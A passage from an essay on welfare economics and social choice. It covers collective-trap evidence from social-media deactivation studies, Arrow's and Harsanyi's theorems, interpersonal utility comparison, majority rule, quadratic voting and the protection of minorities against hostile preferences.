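The Facebook users were deciding whether to leave while nearly everyone else stayed. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked American college students about leaving TikTok and Instagram together as well as alone. They asked three questions about a four-week deactivation:

1. How much would you need to leave while everyone else stays? TikTok users wanted $55 on average.
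2. How much would you need to leave if all the other participating students at your university had been asked to leave for money? The average fell to $39.
3. Would you pay, or need payment, to have all the participating students leave, including you? On average, TikTok users would pay $24.

The joint deactivation would go ahead only if the researchers recruited two-thirds of the students at the university, so it was close to a campus-wide ban. For Instagram, the three averages were $47, $37 and a payment of $6. Sixty per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users would pay to have everyone leave.

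The three TikTok figures fit together. If we call it zero when all the participants leave, the averages imply these values for a typical user, in dollars:

| | The others stay | The others leave |
|---|---|---|
| She stays | −24 | 39 |
| She leaves | −79 | 0 |

If the others stay, she loses $55 by leaving, because she goes from −$24 to −$79. If the others leave, she is still $39 better off keeping the app. So she stays whatever they do, and so does everyone else. They all end up at −$24, although they would all be at zero if they all left. Bursztyn and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma. They asked users who would prefer a world without the app why they still used it, and the most common reason was fear of missing out.

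The $55 and the $24 both measure preferences, not happiness, and they are consistent because they are about different choices. Someone at a concert may stand because the people in front are standing, and still wish that everyone would sit. The students might also be happier if they all left TikTok, but the experiment did not test that, and the Facebook study does not settle it because only a small number of users quit.

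A group that counts preferences can go wrong even when nobody is mistaken about their own feelings. If it looked at which apps students use, it would conclude that they are better off because TikTok exists, and it would be wrong about most of the users in this sample, even if they were all well informed and rational. It has to ask students about the options the group is choosing between. It also has to be careful about leaving out preferences about what other people do, because a student may want her classmates off TikTok for her own sake, so that she isn't left out.

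The students may have been expressing a general dislike of technology companies, or of other people staring at their phones. To check, Bursztyn and his colleagues ran the same experiment with map apps. People valued these less when they considered everyone losing them, but the average value stayed well above zero, so general dislike is unlikely to explain the whole result. The sample is a more serious limitation, because only 57 per cent of those who began the TikTok survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and the others may have felt differently. Even a firm result would not show that a law against the app was justified, since many users did not want everyone to leave.

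### Telling errors from other goals

When someone chooses an option that leaves her less happy than another would have, she may have predicted her feelings wrongly. Kahneman and Sugden (2005) describe two common reasons: people underestimate how far they will get used to new circumstances, and they exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about. A family comparing houses may pay more for a spare room, stop noticing it within a year, and spend an extra hour in traffic every day. This is the same kind of error as choosing the longer cold-water trial. If the family wanted the house for the pleasure it would bring, correcting the forecast helps them whether we count happiness or informed preferences.

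A person may also correctly predict which option will make her happier and still choose another. If she does so from weakness of will, like a smoker who wishes she could stop, she is making an error by her own standards. But if she takes a less pleasant job because she thinks the work is worth doing, and stands by that choice after thinking it over, she is pursuing a goal other than happiness.

To find out which of these applies to them, the hundred people who all prefer Y to Z could each write down how happy they expect to be under each option. Those who expect to be happier under Y are wrong about Z, and the group should tell them so and ask again which option they prefer. Those who expect to be happier under Z have some other reason for preferring Y, and the group should ask what it is.

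## Can wants or feelings be added up across people?

Even if all hundred people could explain why they prefer Y to Z, the group would still have to combine what its members want or feel. Rankings are easiest to start with, because people can rank outcomes without measuring how strongly they want them.

### Rankings alone

Suppose three sisters inherit a house and have to sell it, let it or keep it for themselves.

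| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Sell | Let | Keep |
| Beth | Let | Keep | Sell |
| Cora | Keep | Sell | Let |

Ada and Cora prefer selling to letting, Ada and Beth prefer letting to keeping, and Beth and Cora prefer keeping to selling. Each option loses to another by two votes to one, so the majority has no favourite. If the sisters vote on two options and then put the winner against the third, the result depends on which two they start with.

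They could avoid cycles by giving each option points for its place in each person's ranking, but then removing one option can change the order of the others. In the group of a hundred, suppose everyone gives two points to her first choice and one to her second. Y gets 140 points, X gets 120 and Z gets 40. If Z then drops out and everyone gives one point to the option she prefers, X beats Y by 60 to 40, although nobody has changed her mind about X and Y.

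The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that every rule of this kind has some such fault. He considered rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into a ranking for the group, and set four conditions:

1. Whatever rankings people have, the rule gives a complete group ranking without cycles.
2. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranks it higher.
3. The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
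4. There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always become the group's.

No rule meets all four conditions. Majority voting fails the first, and giving points by rank fails the third. Counting happiness doesn't help if the group knows only which option would make each person happiest, which next and which least. If the sisters' table described their happiness instead, it would contain the same cycle.

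Amartya Sen pointed out that Arrow's rules use very little information. Ada may need the money for an operation while her sisters hardly care what happens to the house, but their rankings don't show this. Sen proved that Arrow's result still holds when each sister also reports how strongly she feels on her own scale, if nobody can compare the scales. If the sisters can compare their gains and losses, they can add them up. If they can compare only who would be worse off than whom, they can choose the option in which the worst-off sister does best.

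### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955, Harsanyi used assumptions about risk to argue that a group should add up its members' preferences. His argument relies on a way of measuring preferences that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) illustrate with fruit in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. If Ann likes bananas best and coconuts least, a banana is given a utility of 1 and a coconut 0. If she likes an apple exactly as much as a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of a banana and a 40 per cent chance of a coconut, the apple has a utility of 0.6.

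This works if her preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. She must rank all gambles consistently. If she prefers one gamble to another, she must still prefer it after someone mixes the same chance of a third thing into both. And no outcome can be so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else. She then always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. The zero and the unit of her scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature.

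Harsanyi assumed that every individual's ranking of gambles satisfies these axioms, and that society's ranking does too. He also assumed that society respects unanimity. If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, society ranks it at least as high, and if it is also better for someone, society ranks it higher. From this it follows that

W(x) = a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x) + b,

where W(x) is the value of outcome x to society, uᵢ(x) is its utility to person i, and the weights aᵢ are all positive. The constant b makes no difference to the ranking.

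To see why, suppose Bob also likes bananas best and coconuts least, with strawberries in between. Compare two gambles on a coin toss. In one, Ann gets an apple and Bob a strawberry if the coin lands heads, and both get coconuts if it lands tails. In the other, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob a coconut, while tails gives Bob his strawberry and Ann a coconut. Each of them has a half chance of the better fruit in both gambles, so the gambles are equally good for Ann and equally good for Bob. Society must therefore be indifferent too. If two coconuts have a social value of 0, this means that

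½ W(apple, strawberry) = ½ W(apple, coconut) + ½ W(coconut, strawberry).

Doubling both sides shows that the value of giving both of them the better fruit equals the value of giving it to Ann alone plus the value of giving it to Bob alone. When only Ann's fruit varies, society has to rank gambles as she does, so the value to society is her utility multiplied by some constant. The same is true for Bob, so the value to society is a weighted sum of their utilities.

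Someone who values equality will object to treating the two gambles as equally good, because the first always leaves Ann and Bob with similar fruit while the second always leaves one of them with a coconut. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to applying the axioms to society at all. Suppose two patients are equally ill and there is only one dose of medicine. According to the axioms, tossing a coin for it is no better than giving it to the first patient, but many people think the toss is fairer.

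*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that if society departs only slightly from unanimous preferences, its ranking is still close to a weighted sum. Harsanyi's result is also compatible with Arrow's, because Harsanyi started from one set of preferences and allowed any weights, while Arrow wanted a single rule for every possible set of preferences.

### Do these utilities measure welfare?

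Sen objected that Harsanyi had not shown that society should add up welfare, and John Weymark later developed the objection. Harsanyi's utilities describe how people rank gambles and may not measure how well their lives go.

Suppose each person's utility is the square root of her welfare, so she is cautious about gambling with it. In one outcome, two people each have 5 units of welfare. In another, one person has 10 and the other has none. Total welfare is the same, but total utility is about 4.5 in the first outcome and 3.2 in the second. A society that adds up these utilities will choose the equal outcome. It satisfies all of Harsanyi's conditions, but it gives priority to people who are badly off rather than maximising total welfare. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that the theorem still links two questions that seem separate, because how cautious people should be about their own welfare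 determines how much society should favour the worse off.

Harsanyi complained that Sen wanted to act like a utilitarian while refusing to call himself one, and called this a "cumbersome camouflage operation". That doesn't answer Sen, because if welfare has a size of its own, adding up something else isn't adding up welfare.

A better reply is that welfare may have had no exact size until someone defined one. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, argues that early utilitarians used words such as "well-being" without settling which quantity they meant, just as someone who says that one box is twice the size of another might mean its height, surface area or volume. Harsanyi chose one exact meaning and then proved something about it, and Greaves thinks he was entitled to do so. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*,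 considered a related defence by Broome and Mathias Risse. He agreed that it used a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but not that it rescued Harsanyi's position.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, answer Sen without redefining welfare. They imagine an observer who, like Bentham, ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare, and they assume she can extend this ranking to gambles while obeying Harsanyi's conditions. Her ranking of riskless outcomes must then also match the ranking by a weighted sum of people's gambling utilities. If outcomes vary enough, the two rankings can match only if each person's utility rises in a straight line with that person's welfare. In the square-root example they don't match, so the observer would have to give up one of the conditions.

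Fleurbaey and Mongin take this to show that the theorem is relevant to utilitarianism after all, though they admit that the weights may be unequal. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) also finds conditions under which utility derived from gambles coincides with utility derived from direct comparisons of how much more someone prefers one thing to another. The paper presents this as a warning that at least one of Harsanyi's axioms is much stronger than it looks.

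The warning seems justified. If utility rises in a straight line with welfare, a person with a good life has no reason to turn down a coin toss that would either double her welfare or reduce it to nothing. Most people would turn it down, and it is hard to see what mistake they would be making. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest an indirect argument for the straight-line view. If society treats people impartially, Harsanyi's conditions imply that the same attitude to risk is right for everyone, and risk neutrality stands out because it is symmetrical. But symmetry is a weak reason to accept such a gamble.

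This dispute matters more to hedonists than to people who count preferences. A hedonist thinks one pleasure can be twice as great as another regardless of which gambles people would accept, so she cannot define a pleasure's size by gambles. Someone who counts preferences needs a measure of their strength, and Broome says gambling utility can plausibly provide one, since it comes entirely from people's preferences. But a timid person's utilities may partly reflect her dislike of risk as well as how much she wants each thing.

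### Agreeing for opposite reasons

The obituary *Philippe Mongin* gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning. They agree only because they expect different outcomes. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) calls this spurious unanimity and denies that it gives society a reason to do what everyone prefers.

Mongin's main example is a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a rich neighbour. Some want it because they expect an influx of goods and people to end a way of life they consider backward. The others expect only a little more convenience, and want the bridge because they think it won't change their way of life. An international organisation has offered to pay for the bridge, but Mongin thinks the organisation should not treat the unanimous support as a reason to build it.

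Suppose two villagers are choosing between plan A, which will bring tourists if a new road opens and keep them away if it does not, and plan B, which will do the opposite. One villager wants tourists and thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the road will open. The other wants quiet and thinks the chance is 30 per cent. Each thinks plan A has a 70 per cent chance of producing the result she wants, so they both vote for it. But whether or not the road opens, one of them will be disappointed. An observer who averaged their beliefs would put the chance of the road opening at 50 per cent and have no reason to prefer either plan.

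Harsanyi's theorem avoids this because everyone in it faces gambles with the same known probabilities, unlike in most real decisions. Mongin had proved earlier that when people differ in both their beliefs and their values, an observer generally can't both satisfy the axioms herself and follow every unanimous preference, unless she copies one person's beliefs or values. Under the stronger unanimity condition, she can't do both even by copying someone.

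One repair is to follow unanimous preferences only when people agree about both the probabilities and the values. This removes the contradiction, but Mongin did not think it was enough, because people can agree about probabilities and still be wrong. Suppose two people each draw a ball from an urn that contains many black balls and a few white ones, and put it back without seeing the other's ball. Both draw white, and each concludes that the number of white balls drawn is probably one. An observer who hears both opinions can work out that the number is two, so she should reject their shared belief.

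If the two had talked first, they would have reached the right answer. A group that counts informed preferences can avoid many of these cases by pooling what people know before asking what they want. A group that counts happiness has to do the same, because adding up everyone's own forecasts would favour plan A for the same bad reason. When the evidence does not settle what the bridge will do, some disagreements will remain, and the group will need a forecast that some of its members reject.

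### Finding the weights for preferences

Even where Harsanyi's theorem applies, it does not determine how much weight each person should get. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) notes that the theorem cannot guarantee equal weights unless the size of the utilities already means something. Doubling all of Ann's utilities and halving her weight leaves the group's ranking of outcomes unchanged. "Equal weights" therefore has no meaning until we know how a point of utility for Ann compares with a point for Bob.

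Harsanyi replied that anyone who ranks outcomes in the way he described acts as if she were comparing people, just as a consistent gambler acts as if she had assigned a probability to every event. This may be true, but a ranking that gave Ann a thousand times Bob's weight would also fit his description.

One method rescales each person's preferences so that her worst option scores 0 and her best scores 1. Suppose we somehow know, on a common scale, how strongly each sister prefers each option.

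| | Ada | Beth | Cora | Total | Ada, rescaled | Beth, rescaled | Cora, rescaled | Total, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell | 10 | 0 | 1 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Let | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Keep | 0 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.75 |

Selling the house wins on the common scale, but keeping it wins after rescaling. Rescaling gives each sister the same range of influence, which seems fair if nobody can tell who cares more. But we know that Ada needs an operation, and rescaling gives the gap between her best and worst options the same weight as Cora's, although Ada's gap is two and a half times as large.

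Rescaling also breaks Arrow's third condition. Suppose the sisters could give the house to a cousin. Ada thinks this would be as bad as keeping it (0), but Beth and Cora hate the idea (−16 each). Beth and Cora's other options all look good by comparison, so rescaling puts them between 0.8 and 1. Selling gets 2.65, letting 2 and keeping 1.95, so selling wins. An option that nobody wants has changed the result, and a sister who realised this could suggest terrible options to get her way.

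A group could prevent this by fixing the ends of each person's scale at the best and worst lives possible for them, whichever options are available. Ada's operation would then probably take up more of her scale than the garden takes up of Cora's. But the group would still be assuming that everyone's best possible life is equally good and everyone's worst equally bad. Someone with modest hopes may have less to gain than someone who wants a great deal. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) shows that several well-known ways of combining preferences, including rescaling, are sums of utilities that differ only in their unit, so choosing one of them means choosing how to compare people.

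Harsanyi hoped to derive comparisons between people from preferences themselves. In Broome's example, someone might prefer being Antony to being Cleopatra, where being Cleopatra includes having her character and tastes as well as her life. If people have such "extended preferences", they can rank Ann's life with an apple against Bob's life with a strawberry. Their preferences about gambles between lives would then show how large the differences are.

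Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, gives the example of Paul, a struggling artist who loves art. Paul assigns 1 to the best life he can imagine, being a successful artist who loves art, and 0 to the worst, being a struggling artist who wishes he were a banker. He would trade his present life for a gamble between those two lives only if it offered more than an 80 per cent chance of the best, so his own life scores 0.8. He gives 0.3 to the life of a successful banker who loves banking.

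If Paul gradually came to love banking, he might score that life at 1. If we judge it by his present preferences, we ignore how he would see it while living it, but if we use his later preferences, we ignore his present wish not to become that kind of person. Voorhoeve thinks both options are unsatisfactory, and suggests measuring welfare by a list of things that people with different ideas of a good life would all recognise as valuable.

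Different people's extended preferences can also conflict. Voorhoeve imagines Rob, who would rather be a successful banker who loves banking than a struggling artist who loves art. Paul and Rob thus rank these two lives in opposite order, and a third person's preference would only add another opinion. Voorhoeve notes that two people who ranked lives purely by pleasure would rank all lives alike, even if one enjoyed only music and the other only food. But their comparisons would then be based on pleasure rather than preference.

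### Finding the weights for feelings

Lionel Robbins's doubt about comparing different people's satisfactions applies to feelings too, since nobody can look into another person's mind. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, replies that people make some comparisons with confidence, such as that being thrown into boiling water is far worse for one person than a harmless ant bite is for another. This answers the claim that comparisons are impossible in principle, but a group also needs to compare gains and losses that are closer in size.

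Ng's method uses the smallest differences people can notice. Someone who likes two spoons of sugar in her coffee may not notice the difference between 2 and 1.95, or between 1.95 and 1.9, yet still prefer 2 to 1.9. The economist Francis Edgeworth proposed in 1881 that the smallest noticeable step in pleasure is equal for everyone. He called this "a first principle incapable of proof". Ng tries to derive it from a principle about majorities: if at least half of an even-numbered group prefer one option, and none of the others feel enough difference to prefer the alternative, the first option is better.

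Suppose a change makes half the group better off by just less than they can notice, and the other half worse off by just less than they can notice. Ng argues that the group's total welfare stays the same, because the slightest tilt either way would let one half decide. Now apply two such changes to four people, counting each barely unnoticeable amount as one step:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 |
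|---|---|---|---|---|
| First change | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Second change | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Both together | +2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Neither change affects the total, so making both doesn't either. Together, they only give person 1 two more steps and person 4 two fewer. The same argument works for any two people, so a step must be worth the same for everyone. Social welfare is then the unweighted sum of everyone's steps.

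The principle about majorities already contains most of the derivation's conclusion, because it lets one person's noticeable gain outweigh another's unnoticeable loss, however sensitive either of them is. Suppose a wine taster can tell apart forty levels of pleasure between a terrible wine and a superb one, and her husband can tell apart only ten. By Ng's method, replacing the terrible wine with the superb one does her four times as much good as it does him. But she may just be better at telling her pleasures apart. If he says the wine has made his week and she says it was quite nice, few people would conclude that she gained more.

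Surveys avoid counting steps by asking people to rate their happiness or life satisfaction from 0 to 10, but two people who feel the same may give different numbers. If one of them always answers two points higher, the extra points cancel out when a group looks only at changes. It matters more if a point covers more feeling for one person than for the other. Suppose a policy moves Bob from 5 to 6 and Ann from 8 to 6. The total rating falls by one point. But if Bob rarely strays from the middle of the scale, so that one of his points covers as much feeling as three of Ann's, the policy has done more good than harm.

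Experiments can reduce the problem of people using well-being scales differently. Allcott and his colleagues randomly chose which people to pay to leave Facebook, so people with unusual ways of answering were probably about equally common among those who left and those who stayed. Differences in how people use the scale are therefore unlikely to explain why well-being rose, although a month away could itself have changed how people answer. Random assignment helps much less with comparisons between old and young people, or between countries, because these groups may differ in how they answer as well as in how they feel.

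Researchers could also ask everyone to rate the same imaginary person's week, then adjust for those who rate it unusually high or low. This works only if people imagine the week alike and use the scale the same way for the imaginary person as for themselves. Kahneman and his colleagues' neutral point would give everyone a shared zero, but people may still differ in how much feeling each point above or below it represents. Comparing durations can't show whether one person's −5 is as bad as her neighbour's.

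If people answering a life satisfaction survey take 0 and 10 to mean the worst and best lives possible for them, their answers are already scaled to each person's own range, which has the same drawbacks as rescaling preferences. The WELLBY, a unit equal to one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year, also treats everyone's points as equal.

### Does either ground have the advantage?

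Within one person, the theory for measuring strength is better for preferences than for feelings, because her choices between gambles provide a scale without anyone having to observe her mental states. Comparisons between people make somewhat clearer sense for feelings. If two people burn their hands, it makes sense to ask who is in more pain, even if nobody can find out exactly. It is less clear what would make one person's want stronger than another's. It could be how much each would risk to get what she wants, how much the want occupies her thoughts, or how bad she would feel if she didn't get it, and these can give different answers. A group that adds up preferences also has to leave out people's concern for each other's good, to avoid counting that good twice.

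This advantage would disappear if pleasures had no common unit. Broome reports that most modern authors doubt that pleasure and pain are simple quantities that anyone can compare between people.

A group can often decide without exact weights by checking how much the weights would have to change before a different option became best. With the sisters' original numbers, selling the house is best as long as a point for Ada is worth more than six-tenths of a point for Beth or Cora. If the sisters are confident of that, they can sell the house without settling exactly how Ada's needs compare with Beth's and Cora's.

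## What happens to minorities?

The sisters could agree to sell the house because they were willing to compare how much it mattered to each of them. Larger groups usually vote, and in an ordinary vote a person who hardly cares has the same say as one whose livelihood depends on the result. So majority rule doesn't add up people's happiness or the strength of their preferences, even if everyone votes for the option that would make her happiest.

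### Counting heads

The best-known formal argument for majority rule doesn't depend on how good the outcomes are. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that when a group chooses between two options, only majority rule meets four conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out:

1. The rule gives a result, which may be a tie, however people vote.
2. It treats voters alike, so the result stays the same if two people swap votes.
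3. It treats the options alike, so the result reverses if everyone changes sides.
4. If an option is winning or tied and some people switch to it, it wins.

Requiring a two-thirds majority to change a law breaks the third condition, because it favours the existing law. Giving extra votes to people with more at stake breaks the second. These conditions are attractive if the group knows only how people voted, but less so if it also knows how much the result matters to them.

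Suppose a village of a hundred people votes on whether to scrap its bus. Ninety of them drive, and each would save £10 a year. The other ten cannot drive, and the bus is worth £200 a year to each of them. If a pound means the same to everyone, scrapping the bus saves the drivers £900 a year and costs the others £2,000, but the village votes ninety to ten to scrap it.

The political scientist Robert Dahl discussed this kind of case in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956). Americans often say that their constitution protects a minority with strong preferences from a majority that hardly cares. Dahl disagreed and thought no constitutional rule could solve the problem, according to the summary on adambrown.info. Giving every state two senators helps people in small states, whether or not they care more about the question than anyone else. Judges can strike down laws, but Dahl found that most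 of their civil rights decisions up to his time had reduced people's liberties, according to Democracy Paradox's *Robert A. Dahl* (2019). In the most famous of these, Dred Scott (1857), the Supreme Court ruled that black Americans could not be citizens. The minorities that benefit from such checks are too often the rich and powerful.

Majority rule selects the option with the larger total if everyone has the same amount at stake. The Rae–Taylor theorem says that majority rule gives every voter the best prospects if each gets 1 when the result matches her vote and 0 when it doesn't, and is equally likely beforehand to favour either option. In 2010, Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey dropped the assumption of equal stakes and showed that, to get the largest total, a group must weight each vote in proportion to what the voter stands to gain or lose. In the village, each non-driver's vote would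 count twenty times as much as a driver's, and the bus would stay by 200 to 90.

A simple majority can get the right answer even when stakes are unequal. In a vote of sixty to forty, the majority's option has the larger total unless the minority has, on average, more than one and a half times as much at stake. In a vote of ninety to ten, the minority must have more than nine times as much at stake on average for the majority to be wrong, and the non-drivers have twenty times as much.

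### Paying for extra votes

Quadratic voting, which the economist Glen Weyl has promoted, is meant to record how strongly people feel. Each person can buy as many votes as she likes, but the total price rises with the square of the number. If one vote costs 1p, two cost 4p and twenty cost £4.

Suppose each villager thinks that one more vote has a 1 in 500 chance of changing the result. A driver with £10 at stake should pay up to 2p per vote. She buys one vote, because a second would cost 3p more. A non-driver with £200 at stake should pay up to 40p per vote, so she buys twenty, because the twentieth costs 39p and the next would cost 41p. The drivers cast 90 votes and the non-drivers cast 200, so the village keeps its bus.

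Someone who already has v votes pays about 2v pence for the next one. If her stake is s pence and each vote has a chance p of deciding the result, she stops buying when 2v is about ps, so v is about ps/2. If p is the same for everyone, people buy votes in proportion to their stakes, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey's result requires. A flat price would not work, because anyone who thought one vote worth buying would think the same about the thousandth.

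People can cheat by buying votes for each other. Twenty votes cost one person £4, but twenty friends who didn't plan to vote could buy one each for a total of 20p.

A more basic objection is that some people have more money than others. Suppose the non-drivers are poor, and each could pay at most £50 a year to keep the bus, even though she would miss hospital appointments without it. Each would then pay up to 10p for a vote and buy only five. The ten of them would cast 50 votes against the drivers' 90 and lose the bus, though they need it just as much as before.

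The village could instead give everyone the same number of credits to spend on many different decisions. This removes the advantage of wealth, but the credits someone spends on the bus then show only how much she cares about it compared with the other decisions. A person with several urgent needs gets no more credits than a person with none. The same problem arose when the sisters rescaled their preferences to the same range.

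### When the majority dislikes the minority

Even if a group could measure the strength of preferences perfectly, adding them up would not always protect minorities. Suppose 20 of a town's 1,000 residents belong to a despised minority and want to use the public swimming pool, which has plenty of room. Letting them in is worth 30 points to each of them, and keeping them out is worth 1 point to each of the other 980 residents. Keeping them out wins by 980 points to 600.

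In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to counting external preferences, such as the wish to keep other people out of a pool. If a group counts them, what someone gets depends partly on how other people regard her, and not only on what she wants for her own life. The twenty could use the pool if their neighbours liked them. Dworkin thought that counting external preferences made utilitarianism unfair, even though utilitarians say that everybody should count equally.

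Ng worried that kind people's preferences would give too much weight to the people they care about. Hostile preferences have the opposite effect, and even mild hostility can outweigh a person's own welfare when many people share it. Suppose that when a member of the minority gains one point of welfare, each of the 980 minds as much as if he had lost c points of his own. Her gain then changes summed preferences by 1 − 980c. If c is 1/980, her welfare counts for nothing. If c is 1/490, the result is −1, so the group treats her suffering as a benefit.

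R. M. Hare replied that critics make up the numbers in these examples, and that real numbers would rarely favour the bigot. Exclusion usually hurts its victims far more than their presence bothers anyone else. Hare also counted only informed desires, so hostility based on false beliefs about the minority would not count.

This is a fair answer to many examples, but it is weakest for very small minorities. In a country of 60 million, a minority of 60,000 is outnumbered 999 to one. If everyone else is hostile, their preferences can outweigh the minority's even if each is only about a thousandth as strong. Most people may not care even that much about a group they never meet, but then the minority is safe only because its neighbours are indifferent, which is close to Dworkin's complaint.

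Harsanyi excludes hostile preferences, including resentment, however many people hold them. In his chapter of *Utilitarianism and beyond*, he wrote that a hostile person still belongs to the moral community, "but not with his whole personality". Without the hostile preferences, the vote on the pool is 600 points to nothing. He noted that the philosopher Leonard Nelson had proposed a broader rule, which counts only legitimate interests, but had given no clear criterion of legitimacy.

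A group that tries to apply Harsanyi's rule will find some preferences hard to classify. Suppose a swimmer says she doesn't care where the minority swims but enjoys her own swim less when they are in the water. Her preference is about her own afternoon, but she has it only because she is prejudiced. In *The Interpretation of Maximizing Utilitarianism*, Riley (2008) describes Dworkin's argument that the two kinds of preference can be "inextricably tied together" in this way. Harsanyi later admitted that they might be inseparable, but thought a group could still refuse to count choices that are unfair to others.

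That would keep the pool open to everyone. But the group would need to know which choices are unfair before it counted anything, and it can't learn this from people's preferences. Riley also doubts that utilitarians can consistently exclude external preferences while treating all satisfactions as the same in kind. A group that ignored all resentment would also ignore a reasonable complaint, since the twenty may well resent the people who shut them out.

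In their introduction to the same volume as Harsanyi's chapter, Sen and Bernard Williams mention the milder option of giving people's preferences about their own lives more weight than their external preferences. If external preferences had a tenth of the weight, the twenty would win by 600 points to 98. But a much larger or more hostile majority could still outweigh the twenty.

A hedonist would look at how the 980 feel, so those who never visit the pool or think about it lose nothing if the minority swims there, whatever they would say in a survey. This is an advantage over counting every preference. But a swimmer who feels disgusted has lost something, even if her disgust comes from a false belief about disease. A hedonist can try to correct the belief, but until he succeeds he has to count the disgust. Someone who counts informed preferences can ignore the disgust even before the belief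 is corrected.

### Enjoying someone else's torment

The hardest case for a hedonist is a majority that enjoys hurting people. Suppose 50,000 people in an arena watch executioners torture one man. He loses 10,000 points of happiness and each spectator gains 1, so total happiness is 40,000 points higher than it would be without the torture.

One reply is that pleasure in cruelty doesn't count. If this means that the pleasure is not good for the spectators, the reply gives up hedonism and is also hard to believe. Someone could punish a sadist by stopping his fun, which would make no sense if the fun did him no good. And if the only inhabitant of a universe were happy because he wrongly believed that other people were suffering, taking away his one pleasure would not seem to improve anything.

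A more plausible view is that the pleasure is good for the spectators, but a group shouldn't count it when someone else has to suffer for it. A hedonist about welfare can accept this view, but a group that adopts it no longer ranks outcomes only by how much happiness they contain.

Leaving out cruel pleasures also wouldn't protect people from being sacrificed for innocent ones. Scanlon imagined a technician trapped under equipment at a television station, in agony from electric shocks, while millions of people watch a football match. The station would have to interrupt the broadcast to free him at once. The viewers don't know about him and wish him no harm. But with enough viewers, their combined pleasure outweighs his pain, so a group that adds up happiness would judge it better to leave him there until the match ends. Counting preferences gives the same result. Harsanyi's exclusion wouldn't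 help the technician, because the viewers' wish to see the match is about their own evening and isn't malicious.

A hedonist may reply instead that torture reduces happiness in the long run. Spectators become crueller to their families, other people fear that they will be next, and the crowd could have enjoyed a chariot race just as much. These are good reasons to think that real arenas did far more harm than good. But the case against torturing the man then depends on what it does to everyone else. Fear also has the least effect when the executioners take only members of a small sect that nobody else could join, because people outside it can enjoy the show without worrying about themselves.

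The remaining reply is to add rights. Harsanyi thought a utilitarian could justify them by asking which rules would be best if everybody knew about them. People can plan their lives and trust each other only if they know that others will respect their rights. He therefore thought that nobody should infringe these rights for an immediate gain in utility, except in very rare cases. This is a good argument for rights that everybody has, but it less clearly rules out a code that protects everyone except the sect, since the people outside it would still feel secure. To reject that code, a utilitarian would have to show that the sect's fear and suffering outweigh whatever the others gain, which again means comparing totals.

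John Stuart Mill's utilitarianism, as Riley interprets it, gives minorities stronger protection. It holds that the kind of utility we associate with justice is better than any amount of any competing kind. A code of equal rights therefore has absolute priority, and the pleasure of any number of spectators can't outweigh the rights of the man in the arena. But it also means that no amount of ordinary happiness could justify even the slightest infringement of the code. Many hedonists would also object that one pleasure can be better than another only by being more intense or lasting longer.

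### Prude and Lewd

People often object that majority voting is illiberal. Sen (1970) starts from this objection in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*. In his example, society should let you have pink walls if you want them, even if most people would prefer them white. He then proves that respecting even unanimous preferences can conflict with individual rights.

Sen's example involves a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, Prude and Lewd. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but if someone must, he would rather read it himself than expose Lewd to it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, would next like to read it himself, and thinks it would be a waste if nobody did. The points below are invented, but they follow the order of each person's preferences in Sen's example.

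| | Prude | Lewd | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude reads it | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Lewd reads it | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Nobody reads it | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Suppose each man has the final say over his own reading. Prude would rather not read the book, so "nobody" must rank above "Prude reads it". Lewd would rather read it than leave it unread, so "Lewd reads it" must rank above "nobody". But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so if the group respects unanimous preferences, "Prude reads it" must rank above "Lewd reads it", which makes the ranking circular.

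Sen proved that no rule can handle every possible set of preferences, avoid circular rankings, follow every unanimous preference, and give at least two people the final say over one pair of options each. He concluded that a liberal may sometimes have to reject an outcome that everybody prefers.

Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) objects that there is no conflict with liberalism if people are free to make contracts. Prude could agree to read the book on condition that Lewd doesn't. Both prefer this to Lewd reading it, and nobody would have forced them. This is right if they make the agreement. But Prude would still rather not read the book, and once they had agreed, each would be tempted to break his word. To enforce the contract, somebody would have to check what two adults read at home. And if they make no contract, their shared preference doesn't give other people the right to make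 Prude read the book.

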